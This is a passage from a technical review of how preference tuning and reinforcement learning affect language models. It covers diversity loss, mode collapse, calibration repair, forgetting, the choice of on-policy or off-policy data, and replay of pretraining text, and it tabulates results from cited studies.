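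West and Potts asked models for a random integer from 0 to 10. The pretrained models came much closer to a uniform distribution than the tuned models, which strongly favored 7. Llama-Instruct gave 7 most of the time. By the chi-squared statistic, the tuned models were about ten times as far from uniform as the pretrained ones, or further. The supervised version was the least affected. The pretrained models also gave 7 more often than any other number, as people do, so tuning seems to have exaggerated an existing bias.

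Asking for ten numbers at once made all the models' answers more uniform, and some tuned 70B models' answers were then more uniform than the pretrained one's, but only because the tuned models avoided repeats. Their sequences most often contained no repeats, which would happen by chance only about once in 650 tries. Random sequences of this kind most often contain three repeats, as did the pretrained models' sequences.

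The models then played two games against a program that could see their move probabilities and countered the most likely move. In hide-and-seek, the model chose one of seven hiding places. The table gives the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost.

| Model | Rock-paper-scissors, 8B | Rock-paper-scissors, 70B | Hide-and-seek, 8B | Hide-and-seek, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random play | 0 | 0 | 71.4 | 71.4 |
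| Pretrained | −21.6 | −15.0 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| Tulu, supervised | −25.4 | −21.3 | −18.2 | 6.2 |
| Tulu, plus DPO | −34.9 | −34.0 | −50.0 | −30.2 |
| Tulu, full recipe | −40.1 | −33.6 | −55.2 | −33.6 |
| Llama-Instruct | −36.9 | −50.1 | −13.0 | −38.0 |

The DPO stage made play more exploitable in all four columns. But in hide-and-seek the supervised stage did more damage than DPO, 52 points against 32 at 8B and 45 against 36 at 70B. Likelihood training teaches a model to match its training text, and a curated set of model answers may contain much less variety than the web. So a likelihood term on such answers can't be relied on to restore the pretrained model's diversity.

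West and Potts also had people compare four-line poems by the 70B models on four everyday topics. The pretrained model won on originality for every topic, while tuned models always won on pleasantness. When judges picked the poem they preferred, the pretrained model won on one topic and tuned models won on the other three. With 15 poems per topic, these results are only suggestive.

### Sameness across models and typicality bias

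The tuned models also resembled each other. All four favored 7 and avoided repeats, and the tuned poems that West and Potts reproduce share a style very different from the pretrained model's. This is evidence that different tuning recipes can produce similar models, but since all the models started from Llama 3.1, it doesn't show whether models from different developers are also alike.

Sharpening would make separate models more alike if they already agreed on which answers are most likely. Suppose two models both assign probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to the same three answers. They give the same answer 38 percent of the time. If tuning squares those probabilities and rescales them, the models match 50 percent of the time. With the exponent of 11 that DPO produced in the earlier example with $\beta=0.1$, they match 99 percent of the time.

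Preference labels may add sharpening of their own. The hypothesis of typicality bias is that judges favor familiar-sounding text even when it is no better. A simple way to model it is to add $\alpha\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)$ to the true quality of a response, treating the reference model's probability as a measure of familiarity. Among responses of equal quality, the KL-regularized optimum is then

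$$\pi^*(y|x)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}.$$

With $\alpha=\beta=0.1$ the exponent is 2, so an answer that was ten times as likely as an equally good alternative becomes a hundred times as likely. Even a slight bias can have a large effect because DPO and RLHF divide it by a small $\beta$. If this bias is the cause, a better-behaved loss would only reproduce it more faithfully, so the fix has to involve the labels or the reward.

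The poetry experiment gives this idea only limited support. Preference had an average rank correlation of 0.34 with pleasantness and −0.08 with originality. Judges didn't reward originality, but the correlation is too close to zero to show that they penalized it. A direct test would hold quality fixed and check whether judges pick the text to which a pretrained model assigns higher probability.

### Two equally good answers

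Even unbiased judges may not be enough to give a diverse model, because the KL-regularized optimum keeps the reference model's ratio between equally rewarded answers. This is a special case of a formula that GX-Chen and colleagues derive for any two answers:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}+\frac{R(y_1)-R(y_2)}{\beta}.$$

Suppose two correct answers, A and B, each have a reward of 1, and all wrong answers have a reward of 0. The reference model gives A a probability of 0.20, B a probability of 0.02, and wrong answers the remaining 0.78.

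| | A | B | Wrong answers | Ratio of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.78 | 10 |
| Optimum, $\beta=1$ | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.57 | 10 |
| Optimum, $\beta=0.5$ | 0.61 | 0.06 | 0.32 | 10 |
| Optimum, $\beta=0.1$ | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.0002 | 10 |

In this case, weakening the penalty only takes probability from the wrong answers, so it doesn't let the model discover unusual answers, which is what people usually hope a weaker penalty will do. DPO has the same optimum if judges split evenly between A and B.

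In the table, though, B becomes *more* likely than it was, and the mix of correct answers is exactly the reference model's. "Collapse" here means that the optimum fails to even out the two answers. The argument therefore can't explain why a tuned model has less variety among its good answers than the pretrained one had.

That requires unequal rewards. If B's reward is 0.95, A is 16 times as likely as B at $\beta=0.1$ and about 1,500 times as likely at $\beta=0.01$. If B's reward is instead 0.05 higher than A's, A is still six times as likely at $\beta=0.1$, but B is 15 times as likely at $\beta=0.01$. The two are then equally likely only at $\beta\approx0.022$. Rewards for open-ended answers are rarely exactly equal, so one answer will usually be clearly more likely than the others at the optimum.

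*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same formula, that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. It correctly proves that every answer the reference model can give keeps a nonzero probability. But with $\beta=0.001$ and a reward gap of 0.1, one of two answers that were equally likely under the reference model becomes more than $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other, so a user would never see the less likely one.

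Training can also reduce diversity before it reaches the optimum. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) analyzes reinforcement learning with an automatic correctness check and no KL penalty, treating each answer's score as a separate parameter. In this setting, an ordinary gradient step of size 1 raises a correct answer's score by its probability times the total probability of wrong answers. In the example above, the increase is 0.156 for A and 0.0156 for B. A gains more only because the model samples it more often, and the step raises the ratio of A's probability to B's from 10 to 11.5. If this continues, the most likely correct answer eventually takes all the probability, even though both answers earn the same reward.

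A KL penalty would resist this drift, and a model flexible enough to match the optimum should return to the original ratio. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a model too inflexible to match the reference model's full mix of valid answers, though it can easily learn to write a single one. The paper makes the qualitative prediction that, with a weak penalty, training is likely to drift toward that single answer. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, instead blame the mode-seeking reverse KL divergence, which again matters most when the model can't reach its target.

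These explanations can both be true, but they suggest different remedies. If the target is narrow, developers have to change the reward or the penalty. If the target is fine but training doesn't reach it, a different divergence or more careful optimization could help.

### Repairing calibration

Temperature scaling is the simplest way to repair calibration. It divides the model's scores for the possible answers by a number $T$, chosen to minimize log loss on labeled questions. A $T$ above 1 lowers the model's confidence. The ranking of the answers doesn't change, so the accuracy of the top answer stays the same.

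In the earlier example, DPO multiplied the log-odds by $1+1/\beta$, which is 11 when $\beta=0.1$. Setting $T=11$ undoes this exactly, even for other groups of questions with different accuracies. But if tuning didn't affect some questions, and the model still has a well-calibrated confidence of 0.9 on them, the same temperature reduces it to 0.55.

In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found this kind of failure in four preference-tuned models. When they fitted the temperature on questions like the test questions, ECE was between 0.02 and 0.06. In a harder test, they fitted it on general instruction data and tested on multiple-choice questions. Temperature scaling then worsened calibration in two of the four models. Each cell below gives ECE in the harder test, followed by accuracy.

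| Method | Llama 3.1 Tulu 8B | Vicuna 7B | OLMo 2 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 0.178, 66.8% | 0.058, 44.7% | 0.112, 59.7% | 0.335, 59.8% |
| Temperature scaling | 0.251, 66.8% | 0.095, 44.7% | 0.061, 59.7% | 0.274, 59.8% |
| Calibration-aware fine-tuning | 0.171, 64.1% | 0.175, 42.2% | 0.181, 62.5% | 0.204, 49.3% |
| CALM | 0.105, 64.5% | 0.038, 45.0% | 0.088, 59.0% | 0.082, 51.6% |

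Calibration-aware fine-tuning trains the model further with an added calibration objective. Here it improved Mistral's calibration but lowered its accuracy by 10 points, and it made calibration worse for Vicuna and OLMo. When training and test questions matched, it raised accuracy but left ECE near 0.24 on every model. These results come from a team that developed a competing method, although the team did try several settings of calibration-aware fine-tuning for open-ended questions.

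That competing method, CALM, has two levels. At the lower level, the model trains on labeled examples with the usual log loss, but each token's score has an adjustable scale and offset. The upper level picks the scales and offsets that maximize the entropy of predictions on held-out questions. The idea is that tuned models are usually overconfident, so raising entropy should bring their confidence closer to their accuracy, while the lower level keeps their predictions useful. An exact solution would need second derivatives of the whole network, so Jin and colleagues use an approximation that needs less computation.

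Entropy isn't a strictly proper score, and nothing in the upper level identifies the point where confidence matches accuracy, so an underconfident model's calibration would get worse. Jin and colleagues also chose the settings with the lowest ECE among those that kept at least 80 percent of the original accuracy. Mistral's calibration improved, but its accuracy fell by 8 points, and Llama lost nearly 6 points on a separate set of language tests. Results for both models varied noticeably between runs. On open-ended questions from an unfamiliar dataset, the average error fell only from 0.085 to 0.067.

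Xie and colleagues found a larger improvement from supervised fine-tuning after reinforcement learning, but they tested the model on the same tasks they trained it on. The improvement also depended on training the model on its own correct answers. Fine-tuning on the model's own correct solutions to the mathematics problems raised accuracy from 92.5 to 94.6 percent, while fine-tuning on the original solutions cut it to 83.1 percent.

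Another option is to change the reward. Yu and colleagues sample eight answers to each question and give correct answers a bonus for agreeing with the others and wrong answers a bonus for disagreeing with them. If five of the eight give the same wrong answer, each gets a bonus of 3/7 because it disagrees with only three of the other seven, whereas five different wrong answers would each get the full bonus of 1. This makes repetition a better sign that an answer is right. Average ECE fell to 0.108 for Llama, 0.111 for Qwen and 0.130 for Mistral. On the training dataset, Llama's accuracy was 27 percent, compared with 31 percent with the plain correctness reward.

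### Repairing diversity

Raising the temperature makes a model's answers more varied, but doesn't necessarily remove its bias toward certain answers. West and Potts report that bias in random number generation persisted when they used temperature to account for differences in entropy.

GX-Chen and colleagues repair the target by changing the reward. Their method takes the good answer with the highest reference probability as an anchor $z$. Every other answer $y$ whose reward passes a threshold then receives

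$$R(z)+\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}.$$

In the example with two correct answers and $\beta=0.1$, B's reward rises from 1 to 1.23, just enough to make A and B equally likely at the optimum. The method needs no separate measure of diversity, but it relies heavily on the threshold. Suppose the reward function scores a nonsensical answer as correct, and the reference model would write that answer once in a million tries. A remains 200,000 times as likely as that answer under the ordinary objective, but only equally likely under the new one.

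*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability. If the divisor is held fixed when taking the gradient, the average update is $\sum_o r(o)\,\nabla\log p(o)$, the gradient of a log-likelihood with outcomes weighted by their rewards. Without a KL penalty, the optimum gives each outcome a probability proportional to its reward. This change therefore turns reinforcement learning into a kind of generative training. However, the updates are noisy because a rare outcome gets a very large weight whenever the model samples it.

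For preference pairs, one can change the loss itself. The KL penalty combines a reward for entropy with a reward for text that the reference model finds likely, so developers can strengthen the first without the second. With an entropy bonus of weight $\gamma$, the derivation of DPO goes through as before and gives

$$-\log\sigma\left((\beta+\gamma)\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right).$$

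In the example where A is right 60 percent of the time, setting $\gamma=1$ leaves A's probability at exactly 0.60 for every $\beta$. It also reduces the probability ratio between two equally good answers from 10 to about 1.2 when $\beta=0.1$. But it flattens the reference model's distribution everywhere. If the reference model makes a gibberish answer a million times less likely than a good one, and the comparisons haven't taught the model that the gibberish is bad, then at $\beta=0.1$ the optimum makes the gibberish only about 3.5 times less likely.

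## Is the loss at fault, or the training data?

Many of the experiments described so far trained a model on answers it would rarely have written itself, such as those in UltraFeedback. Some researchers therefore blame the data for most of the damage. They argue that, whatever loss developers use, they could avoid much of the damage with on-policy data, meaning responses sampled from the model during training.

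Off-policy data can be text written by people or other models, or samples the model itself generated before training. The model's own samples are typical of its output at first but become less so as training changes it.

### How fresh samples correct drift

In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) give a general proof that the DPO loss doesn't constrain responses outside the dataset. The earlier example with three answers illustrates this. At endpoint A, the model gives the third answer 96 percent of the time, and a fixed set of comparisons between the other two contains no evidence about that drift.

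Suppose developers now draw pairs of fresh samples from the model at endpoint A. About one pair in twelve contains the third answer and one of the others. If a judge prefers the chosen answer to the third, the DPO loss on that pair is 3.89, compared with 0.095 on the original pair, so the next update pushes hard against the third answer. If the judge prefers the third answer, the loss is only 0.02 and the drift was an improvement, but the old pairs could not distinguish this case from the first.

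Kim and colleagues also derive how much one training step changes a response's log-probability. The change is proportional to how often the response appears in the data, times the gap between its real win rate and the win rate the model predicts. With on-policy data, the responses users would see most often therefore get the most correction. The formula ignores how training on one response affects the probability of others. When they trained on many pairs at once, many chosen responses still became less likely, which they attribute partly to similarities in meaning.

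Sampling is much better at finding answers that have gained probability than answers that have lost it. If a model gives some good answer once in 20 tries, 64 samples will include it 96 percent of the time. If the rate falls to once in 10,000 tries, 64 samples will include it 0.6 percent of the time. A judge will then almost never see the answer, so training has little chance to restore it.

### Sampling and negative gradients

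Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, were among the first to vary both the data source and how training lowers the probability of rejected responses, which they call a negative gradient. In one set of tasks, the reward depended only on response length. When the best length was rare under the reference model, both on-policy sampling and negative gradients helped, and DPO on fresh samples did better than offline DPO, reinforcement learning or likelihood training on fresh samples. When the best length was already typical, all the methods did about equally well.

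These experiments measured reward, so they show how to improve answers faster, not how to preserve the rest of the distribution. But Tajwar and colleagues also tracked likelihoods, and those results count against the view that the data is at fault. When they trained Pythia 1.4B on pairs written by the reference model, both responses became less likely. When they trained Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback, which contains answers from other models, the chosen responses became more likely. They attribute this to the UltraFeedback answers differing more in meaning, since a pair might contrast GPT-4 with GPT-3.5. The larger model may also have helped.

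### Forgetting and distance from the starting model

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) later measured forgetting directly. It trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or tool use, with either supervised fine-tuning or GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, without a KL penalty. It then tested the models on six unrelated benchmarks, including general knowledge and coding. At the same accuracy on the new task, the models trained with reinforcement learning had forgotten much less. In mathematics, even small gains from supervised fine-tuning came with a sharp drop on the unrelated benchmarks.

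The best predictor of forgetting was $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$, where $\pi_0$ is the starting model, $\pi$ is the fine-tuned model, and the prompts come from the new task. This divergence is the average fall in the log-probability of the starting model's own responses, the same quantity used in the expected-decline argument. A quadratic curve in it explained 71 percent of the variation in forgetting among the language models. In a toy problem with a small image classifier, it explained 96 percent, while measures of how far the weights had moved explained 34 to 58 percent.

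The toy problem also tests more cleanly whether the loss or the training data causes forgetting. The network had to label a handwritten digit as odd or even by naming any digit of the right parity, so many different labelings were fully correct. Fine-tuning on an arbitrary correct labeling made the network forget how to classify pictures of clothing. Fine-tuning on the correct labeling closest to the network's existing predictions caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. The likelihood loss was the same for both labelings, so the difference between them came from the labels.

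Shenfeld and colleagues explain the advantage of reinforcement learning with a result about rejection sampling. Among all distributions that give only correct answers, the one with the smallest $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$ is the starting model's own distribution with the wrong answers discarded. In the earlier example with two correct answers, the starting model gave A a probability of 0.20 and B a probability of 0.02. Discarding the wrong answers leaves A at 0.91 and B at 0.09, with a divergence of 1.51. Imitating a teacher that always writes B is just as accurate, but its divergence is 3.91. They prove that reinforcement learning finds the closest solution, but the proof relies on assumptions that neural networks don't generally satisfy. The theorem also uses the opposite direction of KL divergence from the one that best predicted forgetting, though both directions predicted it well in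 the toy problem.

### How fresh the samples must be

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) kept the likelihood loss fixed and changed the source of the training answers. They trained Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or arithmetic puzzles (Countdown). For each target task, the table shows the average number of points two of the models lost on the other tests, which included mathematics and safety.

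| Model and training | IFEval | MMLU | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuned on answers by Llama 3.3 70B | 26.2 | 28.9 | 24.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuned on its own earlier answers | 6.9 | 34.6 | 25.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, GRPO | 1.6 | 0.3 | −0.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, fine-tuned on answers by Llama 3.3 70B | 6.2 | 11.9 | 29.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, fine-tuned on its own earlier answers | 3.0 | 14.0 | 19.5 |
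| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, GRPO | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

Training a model on its own answers was not enough to prevent forgetting when it had written them all before training began. This lowered MMLU scores slightly more than training on the larger model's answers did. But when Chen and colleagues collected new answers from the model at the start of each epoch and kept the correct ones, likelihood training was at least as accurate as ordinary fine-tuning and caused little or no more forgetting than GRPO. They tested this on two Qwen models and two target tasks. This result is the best evidence that stale data, rather than the likelihood loss, causes much of the forgetting.

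They also ruled out two other explanations for GRPO's advantage. Removing its KL penalty usually made little difference, except when they trained Llama models on instructions. REINFORCE, a simpler reinforcement learning method, learned less than GRPO but also forgot little. A lower learning rate reduced forgetting in supervised fine-tuning, but the model then didn't reach the same accuracy on the target task.

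The evidence for the KL account was weaker. Across models, methods and tasks, divergence and forgetting had a correlation of only 0.52. Qwen 1.5B lost 14 points at a divergence of 3.0 on MMLU, while Llama 1B lost nothing at a divergence of 70.6 on Countdown. Such comparisons may be unfair because response lengths differ between tasks. But *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) also describes a model trained with reinforcement learning that retained more than a fine-tuned one despite a larger divergence. Divergence from the starting model seems to be a useful predictor of forgetting within one task, but not in general.

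Other evidence points to particular parts of the data. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) identifies tokens to which the model assigns very low probability while concentrating its probability elsewhere. Ignoring the loss on tokens in the bottom 15 percent for both probability and entropy nearly eliminated forgetting on the paper's benchmarks. The paper attributes forgetting to conflicting examples rather than to fine-tuning itself. However, the intervention could equally count as a change to the loss, since the likelihood loss gives those tokens such large gradients.

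### The same answers under different losses

Lin and Han (2026), in *Surgical Post-Training*, present the strongest case that the loss matters too. They collected wrong solutions to mathematics problems from Qwen3-8B and had Gemini 2.5 Pro correct them with as few edits as possible. The corrected solutions were close to what Qwen would write, and Lin and Han trained on them with several losses. One of these, SPoT-BCO, scores each response separately:

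$$-\log\sigma(r_w-\delta)-\log\sigma(\delta-r_l).$$

Here $r_w$ and $r_l$ are $\beta$ times each response's log-ratio to the reference model, and $\delta$ is a running average of these rewards. The table gives IFEval accuracy, which was 83.0 percent before training.

| Loss | Solutions by Gemini | Qwen's solutions, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 79.6 | 80.0 |
| DPO | – | 84.7 |
| SPoT-BCO | 82.6 | 84.8 |

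Changing the loss made more difference here than changing the data. The SPoT-BCO run on Gemini's solutions used only 2,000 examples, but the score was still 84.1 with 2,000 corrected solutions. Training on the model's own samples did not guarantee retention either. Accuracy fell to 81.5 percent after fine-tuning on Qwen's own correct solutions and to 81.2 percent after GRPO.

To find out whether the rejected responses were responsible, Lin and Han trained on the corrected solutions alone with the loss $-\log\sigma(r_w)$. IFEval accuracy was 83.7 percent, so the model retained its ability to follow instructions without training against rejected responses. They attribute this to the loss's comparison with the reference model, which shrinks the gradient weight on a response as it becomes more likely than it was under that model. With $\beta=0.1$, a rise of 50 in log-probability cuts the weight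 to about one seventy-fifth of its starting value, whereas the weight in an ordinary likelihood loss stays constant.

This may just be a form of early stopping, as Lin and Han describe it. Average accuracy on mathematics was 46.8 percent before training, 45.3 percent after training with this loss, and 46.9 percent after DPO, so the models may have forgotten little because they learned little. SPoT-BCO is better evidence because it raised mathematics accuracy to 52.1 percent, more than the 50.5 percent from likelihood training on the same corrected solutions, and still scored higher on IFEval.

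*CroCo* (2026), a study of multilingual preference tuning, supports part of this result. It trained EuroLLM-9B on responses written by a smaller model, aya-3B. On this off-policy data, DPO did better than supervised fine-tuning and caused no catastrophic forgetting. But its gains over the starting model were at most 1.7 points and often close to zero, much smaller than the gains from DPO on EuroLLM-9B's own responses. For this model, the mismatched data mainly limited how much DPO helped.

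### What on-policy data leaves unsolved

The refusal experiment by Razin and colleagues shows that displacement between similar answers can do serious harm even when the model wrote both. They also found displacement with IPO, and in pretrained models that had skipped supervised fine-tuning. High-quality chosen responses can lose probability too, which is partly why NVIDIA added a likelihood term to DPO. However, Razin and colleagues sampled the responses for the refusal experiment only once, before training. New samples during training would have included some of the unsafe answers that gained probability, and a judge could have marked them as worse than a refusal. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against relying on the model's earlier responses, but weaker evidence against continual sampling.

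But continual sampling loses good answers when the model stops producing them. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, saved the successful solutions from GRPO runs on logic puzzles, mathematics and coding. They then fine-tuned the original model on these solutions with an ordinary likelihood loss, once in the order GRPO had found them and once in random order. Training in the original order caused more forgetting in all six settings. In five of them it also lowered pass@64, the chance that at least one of 64 samples is correct. For Qwen 2.5 3B on mathematics, pass@64 was 51.9 percent in the original order and 59.4 percent in random order.

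This qualifies the case for fresh data. Random order mixes early solutions with late ones, while the original order shows the model only what GRPO was producing at each stage. During reinforcement learning, developers can't include solutions from the future, but they can replay old ones. Shen and colleagues added a likelihood term on past correct solutions to GRPO, with a weight of 0.1. Pass@64 rose in all eight settings, and single-sample accuracy rose in seven. For Llama 3.2 3B on mathematics, replay raised pass@64 from 42.7 to 57.8 percent but barely changed single-sample accuracy, so an ordinary accuracy test would have shown almost none of the benefit.

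On a puzzle that assigns digits to letters, replay raised single-sample accuracy from 31.8 to 58.6 percent. Without replay, the model stopped finding correct solutions to the training puzzles, so every sample received the same reward, which gave GRPO no training signal. A KL penalty toward the starting model can't fully replace replay, since it protects only what that model could already do, and it also slowed learning. These results favor combining fresh samples, which expose new errors, with a likelihood term on older successes so the model can still produce them.

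### When other models' answers help more

A model can learn only from differences among the answers it sees. If it writes a good answer 2 percent of the time, two samples will include a good answer for only about 4 percent of prompts, so most comparisons will be between poor answers. Sun, Li and colleagues tested how much this matters in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice?* (2025). They ran two rounds of DPO on three models, using either UltraFeedback responses or the model's own samples in each round. The same ranking model judged all the pairs. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

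| First round | Second round | Llama 3 8B | Zephyr 7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Other models | None | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| Own samples | None | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Other models | Other models | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Other models | Own samples | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| Own samples | Other models | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 |
| Own samples | Own samples | 44.5 | about 19 | 5.6 |

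Llama 3, which had already been through extensive post-training, always did better when trained on its own samples. Zephyr, which had only had supervised fine-tuning, did best when trained on other models' answers first and its own afterwards. Phi-2, the smallest model, gained little whichever answers it was trained on. Sun and colleagues propose that preference tuning has an early stage, in which a model benefits from diverse answers, and a later one, in which it benefits from high-quality answers closer to its own.

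Identifying a model's stage by which data works better makes the account a little circular, so Sun and colleagues propose a separate test. It estimates whether the existing dataset or the model's own output is closer to the distribution implied by the judge's preferences. But the experiment measures win rates, so it doesn't show that Zephyr's best schedule also preserved its calibration or knowledge. For models that assign low probability to the chosen answers, *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (2026) suggests starting instead with supervised fine-tuning on easy questions, followed by DPO.

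### An experiment that would separate the causes

An experiment could separate the effects of the loss and the data by varying them independently. The losses could be likelihood training on chosen responses, DPO, and DPO with a likelihood term. The experiment would use each loss to train the same starting model on responses from another model, on responses the starting model generated before training, and on responses the model regenerates throughout training. All nine runs would need the same prompts and judge, and they would have to be compared at equal progress on the target task. Otherwise, a method could appear to forget less only because it had learned less.

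The closest existing experiment is a comparison of four methods by Shenfeld and colleagues on science questions.

| | No push against wrong answers | Push against wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh samples | Reinforcement on correct answers only | GRPO |
| Answers from other models | Supervised fine-tuning | SimPO |

The two methods in the top row retained prior abilities similarly well, and the two in the bottom row forgot similarly. So forgetting depended on the source of the answers, not on whether the method pushed against wrong ones. But the experiment covered only one task and one 3-billion-parameter model, and GRPO and SimPO differ in more than their data. SimPO also has no reference model, which Lin and Han consider the main protection against forgetting. Running DPO on answers from both sources would test their explanation.

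Theoretical comparisons can also confound the objective with the target. In the model of *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, supervised fine-tuning on new data alone drives the old behavior's probability to zero, while reinforcement learning preserves it. But only the reinforcement learning target includes the old behavior, so, as *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) points out, the comparison depends on the targets as well as the objectives. Mixing old data into fine-tuning adds the old behavior to its target, and the optimum then keeps that behavior in the same proportion as in the data.

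The existing results are compatible if data and loss both matter. Chen and colleagues kept the likelihood loss fixed and greatly reduced forgetting by refreshing the answers. Lin and Han kept the corrected solutions fixed and gained almost 5 points on IFEval by changing the loss. We can't use these numbers to rank the two causes, because likelihood training did much less damage to Lin and Han's model to begin with. These studies also mostly measured accuracy. Fresh samples could prevent forgetting and still leave a model overconfident, as in the earlier example of reinforcement learning with a perfectly accurate reward.

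## Does training on pretraining text preserve what the model knew?

A likelihood term on the kind of text used for pretraining covers much more of the original distribution than one on chosen responses to chat prompts. Researchers call this replay because the model trains again on text similar to what it has already learned from. Replay takes extra computation and can preserve parts of the distribution that developers wanted to change.

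### The alignment tax

The alignment tax is the capability a model loses when developers make it more helpful, honest or harmless. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, measured it for two mild interventions, neither of which was preference tuning. The first was a prompt of 14 example conversations, about 4,600 words long. The second, context distillation, trains the model to behave as if that prompt were always there. If $C$ is the prompt, $p_0$ the original model and $X$ text from a large corpus such as the pretraining data, the loss is

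$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(X|C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big).$$

On two tests of Python programming, the prompt lowered the scores of small models but raised those of models with 13 and 52 billion parameters. On LAMBADA, which tests how well a model predicts the last word of a passage, both interventions lowered scores slightly at every model size, though the formatting of the test changed scores by much more. Askell and colleagues warned that stronger interventions might still reduce performance substantially.

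### InstructGPT's pretraining term

Reinforcement learning turned out to be costlier. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 to produce InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. After supervised fine-tuning, they used RLHF with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. Scores on several standard language tests fell. To reverse this, they added the log-likelihood of pretraining text to the objective:

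$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\right]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D_{\mathrm{pretrain}}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(z)\big].$$

They set $\beta=0.02$ and $\gamma=27.8$ and used eight pretraining examples for every response the model generated, which doubled the training time. With four, the loss on pretraining text often rose during training. With 32, human ratings seemed to improve in preliminary tests, but training took several times as long.

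The table shows results for the largest model, which has 175 billion parameters. HellaSwag tests common sense and is scored by accuracy. SQuADv2 and DROP test reading comprehension and are scored by word overlap with a reference answer.

| Test | Worked examples in the prompt | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Yes | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| SQuADv2 | Yes | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
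| SQuADv2 | No | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP | Yes | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| DROP | No | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French to English (BLEU) | Yes | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| French to English (BLEU) | No | 38.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |

With worked examples in the prompt, the pretraining term reversed all of the loss on HellaSwag and SQuADv2 and about three quarters of it on DROP and translation. Without examples, it reversed only 15 percent of the loss on DROP. Some of that loss may come from the form of the answers rather than lost knowledge, because a correct answer in a full sentence overlaps less with a short reference answer, and worked examples show the model what form to use. Supervised fine-tuning may also have caused much of the loss before reinforcement learning began, since a version of GPT-3 with only that training scored 15.8 on DROP without examples.

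The pretraining term had little effect on which answers people preferred, but it didn't stop the decline indefinitely. When Ouyang and colleagues trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model for twice as long, its scores on DROP and SQuADv2 fell from above GPT-3's to slightly below.

### Restoring the faults as well

Pretraining text also contains stereotypes and misconceptions. Ouyang and colleagues tested for stereotypes with CrowS-Pairs, a set of sentence pairs that differ mainly in the group of people they describe. They measured the entropy of the model's choice between the two sentences, which is 1 bit when both are equally likely. The average was 0.410 bits for the largest GPT-3, 0.326 after PPO and 0.413 after PPO with pretraining text. On a similar test of gendered pronouns, the values were 0.735, 0.618 and 0.737. In both tests, adding pretraining text brought the entropy almost exactly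 back to its original level.

This is unusually direct evidence that replay can restore a distribution and not just test scores. But these sentences had no instruction before them, so they resembled pretraining text. When Ouyang and colleagues put an instruction to be respectful before the CrowS-Pairs sentences, entropy was 0.362 for GPT-3, 0.270 after PPO and 0.243 after PPO with the pretraining term. Replay seems to have protected the model's behavior mainly on text similar to the replayed data.

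Adding pretraining text to PPO lowered scores on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The largest GPT-3 gave true and informative answers to 25 percent of the questions. PPO raised this to 75 percent, and adding pretraining text lowered it to 69. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, PPO raised the rate from 19 to 52 percent, but the pretraining text cut that to 29, erasing most of the gain. A model trained to assign high probability to web text will also assign high probability to common misconceptions. Developers who want to preserve facts but not misconceptions therefore have to choose the pretraining text carefully.

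### Why a stronger KL penalty did not work as well

Ouyang and colleagues tested whether strengthening PPO's KL penalty could replace the pretraining term, using the 1.3-billion-parameter model with GPT-3 as the reference model. Even with $\beta=2$, 100 times the usual value, scores on DROP and SQuADv2 did not fully recover, and the reward fell substantially. A pretraining term with a weight of 20 or more recovered both scores with only a small loss of reward.

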